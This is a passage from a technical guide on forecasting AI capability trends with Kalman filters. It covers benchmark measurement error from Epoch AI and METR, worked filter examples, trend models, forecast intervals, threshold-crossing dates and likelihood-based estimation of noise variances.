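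Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and Epoch AI considers faults at these companies the biggest source of evaluation errors. Some hosts cut responses short. Others refused requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI's test counted those refusals as wrong answers. One host ignored the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem, so the model performed the same at all three levels. New models had more of these problems than established ones. Because the faults mostly lower scores, an early score for a new open-weight model is more likely to be too low than too high, and the forecaster should give it a larger R until someone repeats the test.

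The same model at low and high reasoning effort is in practice two systems with different capabilities, so the difference between their scores is not just noise. The forecaster should pick one effort setting for the whole series. Taking whichever setting scored best on each benchmark would favor scores that are too high by chance, as a frontier series does.

Setup can have a large effect on scores, even on a simple test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which. With a slope of 0.21, the gap would equal 2 ECI points, three times the question-sampling error at a score of 50%. A forecaster who mixes developers' scores with independent ones therefore needs an extra term in R. The forecaster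 can estimate this term from models that have a score from both sources, since the variance of the differences between the two scores is the sum of the two setups' variances.

### Faulty questions

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by fitting an S-curve to each question. Stronger models normally match the official answer more often than weaker ones, but they match it less often when it is wrong. Land and Bikel applied this test to 114 models and seven benchmarks, and used a panel of strong AI models to check the results. The test flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of the keys were wrong.

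Suppose that 4% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and that a model that knows the right answer always loses the point on those questions. A model that should score 50% scores 48%, which makes its capability look 0.4 ECI points too low if the benchmark's slope is 0.21. A model that should score 97% scores about 93%, and its capability looks 4 points too low. The error grows as models improve, so a series based on this benchmark would show a slowdown that hadn't happened. Epoch AI's fitting procedure can offset some of this error by giving the benchmark a lower slope or a higher difficulty, but not all of it, because the fitted curve still rises to 100%.

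Errors on different benchmarks are not always independent, because some of the errors Land and Bikel found came from older datasets that later benchmarks had copied. Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the wrong answer keys that the researchers detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The answers may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

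### Setting R for an ECI reading

Epoch AI does not add up these sources one by one. Its index includes a single noise term for each benchmark, which the fitting procedure estimates from how far actual scores fall from the curve. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the standard deviation of a score is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level, equal to the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. Dividing by the steepness of the curve gives a capability error of 2σ_b / (α√(μ(1 − μ))).

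Before looking at the data, Epoch AI assumes that a typical σ_b is about 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The fitted values may differ, but with a slope of 0.21, a σ_b of 0.1 would mean a capability error of 1.9 ECI points at a score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%.

This is the formula for question sampling with 1/(4σ_b²) in place of the number of questions. A benchmark with σ_b = 0.1 is therefore as noisy as a 25-question test whose only noise comes from question sampling. If the benchmark has 198 questions, sampling explains about an eighth of its variance. The rest must come from the setup and from models being better at some subjects than their overall capability suggests.

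A simpler account treats a benchmark as a sensor that works well only for models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark maker with a fixed number of questions can concentrate them at one difficulty for high precision over a narrow range, or spread them out for lower precision over a wider one. The simplest version assumes the score error is the same everywhere on the curve.

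| Source of error (slope 0.21) | Capability error at 50% | Capability error at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Question sampling only, 198 questions | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's formula, σ_b = 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Constant score error of 10 percentage points | 1.9 | 10.0 |

The constant error is too large for a score of 95%, because real scores vary less near the ends of the scale. Epoch AI's version works better there.

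To combine several benchmarks with independent errors, the forecaster adds up 1/variance for each one and inverts the total to get the combined variance. Two benchmarks with errors of 1.9 points each give a combined error of 1.3 points. Adding two nearly saturated benchmarks, with errors of 4.4 points each, reduces it only to 1.2.

Epoch AI has already done this calculation for published ECI values. It reports a 90% interval, which is 3.29 standard deviations wide for a Gaussian. An interval from 157 to 163 (invented figures) implies a standard deviation of 6/3.29, or about 1.8 points, and a variance R of about 3.3.

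The index's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval. A reasonable R for them is that of models from about the same time with a similar number of scores. Setting R to zero would be wrong because it would force the filter's estimate through both values exactly, although their scores contain as much error as other models' scores.

The published interval can be too narrow when a model's benchmarks resemble one another. Epoch AI's formula treats the error on each benchmark as independent, but a model that does unusually well on one mathematics test will probably do unusually well on others too. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with an index of 160 on mathematics benchmarks and 155 overall. If most of that model's early results were in mathematics, its first ECI would be several points too high, and averaging more mathematics scores would not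 correct it. The forecaster can check for this by leaving out each group of related benchmarks in turn and refitting the model's capability, and can increase R if the results differ by more than the interval suggests.

### Setting R for a METR reading

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11.2 times the bottom, or 3.49 doublings. A Gaussian 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.89 doublings, and the measurement variance R is the square of that, 0.79. If the horizon doubles every four months, one standard deviation equals about 3.6 months of progress.

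The interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, extending 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above it. METR had few tasks long enough to show where Opus 4.5 would start to fail, so the data ruled out short horizons much better than long ones. The basic filter assumes symmetric errors, so it will understate the chance that the true horizon was much longer than the estimate.

A month later, METR re-estimated the same model on its larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and R fell by almost two thirds. The table converts METR's published intervals for several models on that suite.

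| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Standard deviation in doublings | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 0.93 | 0.86 |

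(The first five rows come from before March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent horizons by as much as a quarter.)

The errors are smallest for o3, because the suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than its horizon. They are largest for Opus 4.6, whose horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Using a single measurement noise variance R for all six models would therefore give the Opus 4.6 result far too much weight.

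To calculate the intervals, METR draws a random set of task families from its suite, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the horizon. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The intervals account for the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts, but not for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a person or in the assumed shape of the curve that relates task length to success.

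METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates the error in the human times. When a person completed a task, their time was within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length in 80% of cases. When there was no successful attempt and METR's staff estimated the time instead, 80% of their estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most of the longest tasks have only a staff estimate.

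This error also creates a bias. The tasks with the longest recorded times are the most likely to have times that are too long, so a model that succeeds on them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 0.6 doublings. For models before Opus 4.5 the effect was small. The method is very uncertain, and METR judges that the right correction for frontier models could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A bias that mainly affects the newest models makes recent progress look faster than it was, and a larger R would not remove it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, also treats the human times as known, and its author warns that its intervals are too narrow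 as a result.

The shape of the curve has a comparable effect. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models sometimes do. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data described a strictly better model. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings.

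Treating METR's range of zero to 60% for the human-time correction as a rough 95% interval gives a standard deviation of about 0.34 doublings. Combining that with the published 0.93 for Opus 4.6 gives √(0.93² + 0.34²), or 0.99. The extra error hardly changes R because the published error is already large. The bias matters more, because METR's central estimate of a 30% reduction would lower the reading by half a doubling, or about two months of progress.

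### Errors that readings share

Taking more readings does not average out an error that they all share. If m readings each have a variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, their average has a variance of

s² × (c + (1 − c)/m)

If each reading has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of ten independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When the correlation between readings is 0.5, the average's standard deviation rises to 1.5 points, and adding more readings cannot bring it below 1.4.

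Messing demonstrated the consequences on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI responses. Messing replaced the people with one AI judge using one prompt, and calculated ordinary 95% intervals. With 100 comparisons, the intervals were reasonably accurate. With 2,000, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around an estimate biased by that judge and prompt.

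METR's estimates share errors because nearly all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that suit AI agents, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the published intervals include this error but don't show how much of the total error is shared. METR says only that the error bars for comparing two models are "a bit smaller" than those for each model alone.

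The published variance is therefore probably too large to use as R. It includes error from the particular tasks chosen, which shifts all the readings together and adds little to their scatter around the trend. Because METR's data are public, a forecaster could measure this shared error by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks, refitting every model's horizon on that same set, and calculating how much the errors vary together across models. The remaining error belongs in R.

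When METR changed its evaluation software, it measured five models on the same tasks with the old and new versions, which gives a rough lower limit on the noise. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the other three changed less. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.39 doublings, which implies 0.39/√2, or 0.28, for each measurement. This figure includes variation from reruns and scaffolds, but not from a model's particular strengths on the chosen tasks. For Opus 4.5, R should then lie between 0.28², or about 0.08, and the published 0.29.

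Someone predicting METR's next published horizon on the same task suite can mostly ignore the shared error, since the next reading will contain it too. But to predict how long a task AI agents will really be able to complete, a forecaster has to add the shared error's variance to the final forecast, after the filter has run. Part of this error comes from conventions for measuring human times. For example, METR combines several people's times with a geometric mean. An ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer, which could raise every reading by about a third of a doubling.

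## Running the filter and producing a forecast

Once each reading has a date and a measurement variance R, the forecaster can run the filter. The filter processes the readings in date order and needs to carry only two numbers from one reading to the next, the current estimate of latent capability and the variance of the error in that estimate.

### One reading at a time

Suppose that readings arrive monthly and that capability drifts upward by b points a month. Let m be the estimate after last month's reading and M its error variance. When this month's reading y arrives, the filter makes these calculations:

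p = m + b (the prediction)

P = M + Q (the variance of the prediction's error)

e = y − p (the *innovation*, or the gap between reading and prediction)

F = P + R (the variance of the innovation)

K = P / F (the *gain*)

new m = p + K × e

new M = (1 − K) × P

The second line adds Q because capability may have strayed from its usual drift during the month. The fourth line adds R because the innovation contains two independent errors, one in the prediction and one in the reading. The gain is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate.

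To see where K = P/F comes from, suppose the forecaster picked some other gain. The new estimate would mix the prediction and the reading in the proportions 1 − K and K, so its error variance would be

(1 − K)² × P + K² × R

This is smallest when K = P/(P + R). The earlier rule for Claude Opus 4.6 counted Q/(Q + R) of a surprise as progress. That rule is the special case where the forecaster knows last month's capability exactly, so M = 0 and P = Q.

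### Four readings worked by hand

The following example uses invented readings on a scale like the ECI's. The drift is 1.5 points a month, Q is 1 and R is 4. The filter starts from an estimate of 150 with a variance of 4.

| Month | Reading | Prediction p | Innovation e | P | F | Gain K | Estimate m | Variance M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 151.50 | +1.50 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 0.56 | 152.33 | 2.22 |
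| 2 | 151 | 153.83 | −2.83 | 3.22 | 7.22 | 0.45 | 152.57 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 157 | 154.07 | +2.93 | 2.78 | 6.78 | 0.41 | 155.27 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 158 | 156.77 | +1.23 | 2.64 | 6.64 | 0.40 | 157.26 | 1.59 |

In the first month the prediction is 150 + 1.5 = 151.5, with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The reading is 1.5 points higher. The gain is 5/9, so the estimate rises by 0.83 to 152.33, and the variance falls to (4/9) × 5 = 2.22.

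The second reading is two points lower than the first, but the estimate still rises slightly because the drift adds 1.5 points and the correction for the low reading subtracts only 1.26. In the third month the reading jumps by six points and the estimate rises by 2.7. The innovations of −2.83 and +2.93 are not unusual for these variances, since each is about 1.1 times its standard deviation, √F.

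After four months the standard deviation of the estimate is √1.59, or 1.26 points, and a 95% interval for latent capability runs from 154.8 to 159.7. The readings don't affect the width of that interval. P, F, K and M depend only on Q, R, the starting variance and the dates, so a forecaster could fill in those columns before any scores came out. A run of erratic readings therefore won't widen the interval unless the forecaster changes Q or R.

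*Local Level Model* (Koopman, 2016) shows that the estimate is a weighted average of all the readings so far and the starting estimate. In this example the fourth reading has a weight of 0.40, the third 0.25, the second 0.16, the first 0.11, and the starting estimate 0.09. Capability has been drifting upward, so the filter first adds to each old value the drift since its date. The first reading, 153, enters the average as 153 + 4.5 = 157.5.

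### The settled gain

The gain in the table falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. Each reading reduces the variance and each month adds Q, and eventually the two effects balance. At that point P is the same every month. Since M = PR/(P + R), the balance is

P = PR/(P + R) + Q

Moving the first term on the right to the left-hand side and simplifying gives

P² = Q(P + R)

and the positive solution of this quadratic is

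P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

With Q = 1 and R = 4, P settles at 2.56, the gain K at 2.56/6.56 = 0.39, and the variance after each reading at 1.56. Dividing every variance by R shows that the settled gain depends only on the noise ratio q = Q/R, and the two are related by q = K²/(1 − K).

Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives a useful measure of how long old data matter. It is the number of periods after which a reading's weight has fallen to a tenth of the newest reading's weight. Applied to monthly readings, the formulas give:

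| Noise ratio q | Settled gain | Months until the weight falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 7.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.3 |

The gain responds slowly to the ratio. A hundredfold increase in q, from 0.01 to 1, raises it about sixfold.

With a constant gain, the update becomes

new m = K × y + (1 − K) × (m + b)

Apart from the drift, this is *exponential smoothing*, a rule of thumb in which each forecast is a fixed blend of the latest figure and the previous forecast. The weights on past readings are 0.39, 0.24, 0.15, 0.09 and so on, shrinking by the same factor with each month further back. Shephard credits the link to a 1960 paper by the economist John Muth. Someone who smooths benchmark scores with a weight of 0.39 on the newest one has therefore assumed a noise ratio of 0.25, even if they never considered Q and R.

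AI readings come at irregular intervals and with different variances, so the gain never quite settles. Starting from M = 1.59, a reading after a three-month gap would have a gain of 0.53. If the reading instead came after one month but had an R of 16, because it rested on a few nearly saturated benchmarks, the gain would be only 0.14. Unlike a fixed smoothing weight, the full recursion makes these adjustments automatically.

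### Letting the slope change

A fixed drift is a strong assumption for a forecast a year or more ahead. The *local linear trend model* instead treats the current monthly slope as a second hidden quantity, which follows its own random walk with a variance of Q_s per month. Q is still the variance of the random changes in the level.

The filter now carries a pair of numbers, m = (level, slope), and M becomes a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal holds the error variances of the level and the slope, M_L and M_S. Its off-diagonal entries both hold the covariance M_LS, which measures how closely the two errors move together. Over a gap of d months the level grows by d times the slope, which in matrix form is a matrix T with rows (1, d) and (0, 1). The calculations are the same as before:

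p = T m

P = T M Tᵀ + W

e = y − Z p

F = Z P Zᵀ + R

K = P Zᵀ / F

new m = p + K e

new M = P − K Z P

Z is the row (1, 0), which picks out the level because a reading measures only the level, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. W is the variance that builds up during the gap. It has rows

(dQ + d³Q_s/3, d²Q_s/2) and (d²Q_s/2, dQ_s)

The d³ term arises because a change in slope keeps moving the level afterwards. A change that occurs s months before the next reading shifts the level by s times its size, and adding up the squares of s over the gap gives d³/3. Koopman's version uses whole steps, with independent changes to level and slope at each step. It works for monthly data, but the model above also handles a gap of 17 days.

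No benchmark measures the slope directly, so the filter has to infer it from errors in the level. If capability turns out higher than predicted, the slope was probably too low. Multiplying out the matrices shows how much each estimate moves:

level gain = P_L / F, slope gain = P_LS / F

where P_L and P_LS are entries of P. The covariance grows with the length of the gap, because a wrong slope has had longer to affect the level.

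This example uses invented values of Q = 1, R = 4 and Q_s = 0.01. With this Q_s, the slope typically changes over a year by about 0.35 points a month. With monthly readings, the gains settle at 0.44 for the level and 0.037 for the slope. A reading three points above its prediction then raises the estimated level by 1.3 points and the slope by 0.11 points a month. Over twelve months the slope change adds another 1.3 points, so the year-ahead forecast rises by 2.7 points. Under the fixed-drift model with the same Q and R, the same reading would raise that forecast by 1.2 points. With constant gains, the local linear trend model is again a form of exponential smoothing, and Koopman identifies it with the Holt-Winters method that many businesses use to forecast sales.

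### Gaps, shared dates and the starting point

In a month without a reading, the filter skips the update. In the four-month example, two such months would raise the estimate from 157.26 to 160.26 and its variance from 1.59 to 3.59.

When two readings have the same date, the second update uses d = 0. Suppose a reading of 156 had arrived alongside the 158 in month four, also with R = 4. The second update has a gain of 1.59/5.59 = 0.28 and lowers the estimate from 157.26 to 156.90. Reversing the order of the readings, or entering their average, 157, as a single reading with R = 2, gives the same estimate. If the readings' errors are correlated, the forecaster must put both readings into a single update and replace R with a 2 × 2 matrix that includes the covariance of the errors.

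The filter also needs a starting estimate. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021) lists a known starting distribution among the conditions for the filter to be optimal. Forecasters of AI capability don't have one, so they can use a *vague* start, with a variance so large that the first readings override it. Koopman starts from an estimate of zero with a variance ten million times R. The first gain is then 0.9999999, so the first estimate is almost exactly the first reading, with a variance of about R. Shephard gets nearly the same result by taking the first reading as given and starting the recursion from the second.

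The choice of starting value soon stops mattering for the level. With a vague start in place of 150, the example's final estimate would be 157.33 rather than 157.26. The choice affects the slope for longer, because a local linear trend model with a vague start can't estimate a slope until it has two readings, and its first few estimates are very uncertain. A forecaster with a short series may prefer to start the slope from a reasonable guess, with a variance that reflects how uncertain the guess is. The guess has to come from other information, because taking it from the readings the filter is about to use would count them twice.

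### When the filter gives a straight line

If Q and Q_s are both zero, latent capability follows a straight line. If the starting estimate is also vague and R is the same for every reading, the filter finds exactly the line that ordinary least squares would fit. The table shows the filter's results for the same four readings, with R = 4.

| After reading | Level | Slope | Standard deviation of slope | Level gain | Slope gain |
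|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 151.00 | −2.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 155.67 | +2.00 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 157.90 | +2.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

After two readings the line passes through both points, and its slope is negative because the second reading was lower. The third reading is eight points above the resulting prediction of 149, and the filter adds half of that innovation to the slope. After the fourth reading, the line has a slope of 2.1 and reaches 157.9 in month four. Least squares gives the same line, which passes through the average date of 2.5 and the average reading of 154.75 with a slope of 10.5/5 = 2.1.

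Singpurwalla, Polson and Soyer (2017), in *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering*, describe the Kalman filter as an efficient way to solve the least-squares problem, which they trace to Gauss's work on planetary motion in 1795. The filter processes one observation at a time and reaches the same answer as Gauss's method, which needed all the observations at hand to fit an orbit. If the observations have different variances, the filter gives a weighted least-squares line, with more weight on the more precise observations.

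The gains never settle when both process variances are zero. After n evenly spaced monthly readings they are

level gain = 2(2n − 1) / (n(n + 1)), slope gain = 6 / (n(n + 1))

By the fortieth reading, the level gain is 0.10 and the slope gain is 0.004. A real change of pace then would barely alter the fitted slope for many months, which is why a straight line adjusted so slowly to reasoning models. With the settled slope gain of 0.037 from the earlier example, the filter would revise its slope about ten times as fast.

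Koopman notes that setting only Q_s to zero gives a random walk with constant drift, while setting only Q to zero gives a smooth curve whose slope changes over time.

### Filtering and smoothing

The estimate for month two in the worked example was 152.57. Two months later, readings of 157 and 158 suggest that the month-two reading of 151 was unluckily low and that capability that month was higher than estimated. The original estimate was still the right one for someone forecasting in month two.

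Villani, in *State-space models*, calls the first kind of estimate *filtered* and the second *smoothed*. A filtered estimate for a date uses only the readings up to that date, and a smoothed one uses the whole series. To calculate smoothed estimates, the forecaster runs the filter to the end and then works backwards:

smoothed(t) = m(t) + J × (smoothed(t+1) − p(t+1)), where J = M(t) / P(t+1)

If later data put capability in month t+1 above the filter's prediction, part of the difference is added to the estimate for month t.

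| Month | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate | Filtered variance | Smoothed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152.33 | 152.13 | 2.22 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 152.57 | 153.53 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 155.27 | 155.58 | 1.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 157.26 | 157.26 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The filtered and smoothed estimates agree in the last month because no later data exist, so smoothing doesn't change a forecast made today. It is useful for historical questions, such as whether progress sped up in 2024. It would invalidate a backtest, though, because the smoothed value for September 2024 depends on readings from 2025 and 2026. A chart of smoothed estimates also makes a turning point look easier to spot than it was at the time.

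### The forecast and its variance

To forecast, the forecaster runs the prediction step and omits the updates. The *lead time* h is the number of months from the last estimate to the date of the forecast. Under the local linear trend model the forecast's mean is

level + h × slope

and its variance is

M_L + 2h × M_LS + h² × M_S + hQ + h³Q_s/3

M_L is today's error in the level, which stays the same size at every forecast horizon. The h² term is today's error in the slope. An error of 0.3 points a month becomes 3.6 points after a year and 7.2 after two, and squaring these gives the h². The covariance term is usually positive, because a run of readings that are too high by chance makes the estimates of both the level and the slope too high. The last two terms are future process noise, so improving today's benchmarks could not reduce them.

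With Q = 1, R = 4 and Q_s = 0.01 as before, after a few years of monthly readings the filter settles at M_L = 1.77, M_LS = 0.149 and M_S = 0.114. The forecast variance then divides as follows.

| Lead time | Level error | Covariance | Slope error | Future level changes | Future slope changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
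| 12 months | 1.8 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 39.5 |
| 24 months | 1.8 | 7.2 | 65.7 | 24.0 | 46.1 | 144.7 |

In a one-month forecast, more than half of the variance comes from error in the estimate of the current level. In a two-year forecast, that error contributes about 1%, and more than three quarters of the variance comes from error in the current slope estimate and future changes in the slope. Measuring the newest model more accurately therefore improves a short forecast considerably but a long one very little, except by refining the slope estimate.

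Suppose the level is 157.26 and the slope is 1.5. The forecast for a year ahead is 175.3, with a 95% interval from 162.9 to 187.6. If the forecaster had assumed a fixed drift of exactly 1.5, the variance would be 1.59 + 12 = 13.59 and the interval would run from 168.0 to 182.5. The central forecast is the same, but the second interval is narrower because it excludes uncertainty about the pace of progress.

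Leaving out process noise as well gives the usual trend line. Ho and colleagues extrapolated frontier capability at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, a gain of about 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028. They called this naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. To see how much uncertainty the omitted terms might add, suppose that random changes over a year have a standard deviation of 0.1 units and that the slope has a standard error of 0.05 units a year (both values are invented). Even with no error in the current level, the variance after three years is 3 × 0.1² + 3² × 0.05² = 0.0525. The 95% interval for the gain is then 1.2 to 2.1 units, or between 2.2 and 3.8 years of progress at the trend rate.

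Forecasts of METR's time horizon have to be converted back to hours, because the filter works in doublings. If the central forecast is 48 hours and the standard deviation is one doubling, the 95% interval runs from 12 to 187 hours. The median is 48 hours, but the mean is 61 because the distribution in hours has a long upper tail, so the forecaster should say which one a headline number is.

### Forecasting a score

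All these intervals are for latent capability. The interval for a future reading must also include that reading's measurement error, so its variance is the variance above plus R.

| Lead time | 95% interval for capability | 95% interval for a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | ± 2.6 points | ± 4.7 points |
| 1 month | ± 3.5 points | ± 5.3 points |
| 12 months | ± 12.3 points | ± 12.9 points |
| 24 months | ± 23.6 points | ± 23.9 points |

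One month ahead, the forecast variance for a reading is the F of the recursion. The difference between the interval for capability and the wider interval for a reading matters most at short lead times. If a forecaster published the capability interval, ± 3.5 points, for next month's ECI value, the value would fall outside it about one time in five, even with a perfect model. Using the reading's interval for current capability would make it look more uncertain than it is.

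To forecast a single benchmark score, the capability forecast must also be converted back through the S-curve. *The Price of Intelligence* models the logit of each score as a slope times (capability − difficulty), plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.449. It sets the scale by giving the GPQA Diamond science test a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Suppose a capability forecast on that scale has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 (invented figures). The central forecast for GPQA Diamond is then 88%, and uncertainty about capability alone gives a 95% interval from 80% to 93%. Adding the benchmark's own error raises the standard deviation on the logit scale to √(0.3² + 0.449²) = 0.54 and widens the interval to 72% to 96%. The interval extends further below the central forecast than above it because the curve flattens near the top.

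### Dates for crossing a threshold

Forecasters often want a date instead of a level, such as when frontier capability will pass 170. If the trend is a straight line, the time left is the remaining distance divided by the slope. From 157.26, at 1.5 points a month, that is 12.74/1.5 = 8.5 months.

The forecast's variance turns this into a range of dates. For each lead time, the forecaster calculates

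z = (forecast mean − threshold) / standard deviation of the forecast

and the Gaussian distribution gives the probability that capability is above the threshold at that date. In the local linear trend example, z reaches −1.28, which means a probability of 10%, after 5.4 months. It reaches zero at 8.5 months and +1.28, or 90%, at 15 months. The 80% range therefore extends three months before the central date and six and a half months after it, although the interval for capability was symmetrical. If progress is slower than expected, the trend takes longer to reach the threshold, and the extra time lets the uncertainty grow further.

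Medians and percentiles summarize such a distribution better than the average crossing date does. According to *On competing risk and degradation processes*, if a process has random changes but no drift, the time it takes to reach a threshold has an infinite mean and variance. A Gaussian slope always leaves some probability, however tiny, that the true slope is zero or negative, and that is enough to make the average infinite.

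The probability of being above 170 on a given date is also slightly lower than the probability of having reached 170 by then, because capability in this model can cross the threshold and fall back. For a frontier that keeps its best models available, the first crossing is what matters. Engineers face the same question when they predict when a worn machine part will fail. *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach for the Integrated Predictive Maintenance* (2022) defines failure as the first time a part's wear reaches a limit. With a known drift, the time to the first crossing follows a lopsided distribution called the inverse Gaussian, whose mean is the remaining distance divided by the drift. If the current level is exactly 157.26, the drift exactly 1.5 and Q = 1, capability has a 50% chance of being above 170 after 8.5 months and about a 55% chance of having crossed it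 by then.

When the slope is uncertain and changing too, simulation is easier than algebra:

1. Draw a starting level and slope from the Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance M.
2. Move them forward in short steps, adding random changes with variance W each time.
3. Record the first date on which the level passes the threshold, or note that it never does within the period.
4. Repeat some ten thousand times and count the share of paths that have crossed by each date.

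The forecaster should report the share that never cross instead of dropping those paths, since dropping them would bring the median date forward.

A question about published scores needs a different simulation, with release dates and measurement errors added to each path. Delays in releasing and testing models push back the date a score first passes the threshold, but measurement errors can bring it forward, because one large positive error can be enough. If five models had a true capability of 168 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance that at least one would score above 170 would be 58%.

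*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI milestones, concludes that using a trend to predict a date makes sense only under certain conditions. These include a clearly defined target, comparable observations, and an uncertainty estimate that covers changes in the measuring instrument. The recursion above assumes that the instrument stays the same. An ECI of 170 may not mean the same capability after Epoch AI next refits the index, so the forecast should name the version of the index that will settle the question, or add a variance for revisions.

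The assumed shape of the trend can matter more than any of these refinements. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several shapes to the time-horizon data and finds that they fit about equally well. With steady doubling, the average forecast for a horizon of one month of human work is September 2028, with a 95% interval from March 2028 to May 2029. With a quadratic trend, which accelerates, it is November 2027, with an interval from March 2027 to October 2028. For a horizon of 125 years, the average is July 2032 with steady doubling and December 2029 with the quadratic trend, while a trend that levels off almost never reaches it. A local linear trend model includes some of this uncertainty, because its slope can rise or fall after the last reading. But its central forecast always continues at the latest estimated slope, so its median dates will be too late for a forecaster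 who expects progress to keep accelerating.

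## Estimating the noise variances from the likelihood

Evaluation data give a rough value for the measurement variance R, but nobody publishes a process variance Q for AI capability, so forecasters have to estimate Q, and sometimes R too, from the readings. The standard method is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the variances under which the observed readings are most probable.

### Adding up the one-step predictions

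The joint probability density of a series is the density of the first reading, times the density of the second given the first, times the density of the third given the first two, and so on. The filter has already calculated each of these factors. Before a reading arrives, its distribution is a Gaussian centred on the prediction, with variance F. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the innovations e:

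log L = −½ Σ [log(2πF) + e²/F]

In the first month of the four-reading example, e was 1.5 and F was 9, which contributes −2.14. The four months together give −9.09.

Small variances make the e²/F term in the brackets large whenever a reading differs from its prediction, while large variances raise the log(2πF) term whether or not it does. For a single innovation, the likelihood is highest when F equals e². Over a whole series, the best variances make the predicted errors about as large as the actual ones.

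Lopes (2026) writes the local level model as a single Gaussian distribution over all n readings. This gives the same likelihood as the filter but requires an n × n covariance matrix, whereas the filter needs only one pass through the data. The likelihood formula is also useful when the errors aren't Gaussian. *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation for cointegrated continuous-time state space models* (2017) uses it this way and calls it a "pseudo-Gaussian" likelihood.

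### The fitting loop

The forecaster searches for the highest likelihood by running the filter many times:

1. Choose trial values for Q, R and the drift.
2. Run the filter through the whole series, recording e and F at each reading.
3. Add up log L.
4. Change the trial values and repeat until log L stops rising.

Variances can't be negative, so most programs search over their logarithms. If changes in level and slope may be correlated, Q is a matrix, and Greenberg and colleagues keep it a valid covariance matrix by writing it as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. A search over log Q can't reach Q = 0, so the forecaster should calculate the likelihood there separately.

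The search may also stop at a peak in the likelihood that isn't the highest. Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1)*, simulated 5,000 local level series for each of 24 combinations of length and noise ratio. For each combination, at most 2.5% of the series had more than one peak. Models with more unknowns can have more false peaks, so it is worth starting the search from several places.

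When the filter starts from a vague prior, the first innovation has a very large variance and carries no information about Q or R. The forecaster therefore leaves it out of the log-likelihood sum, or leaves out the first two innovations for a local linear trend model. Alternatively, the forecaster can fit the starting level along with the variances. The two approaches give very different results when Q is small.

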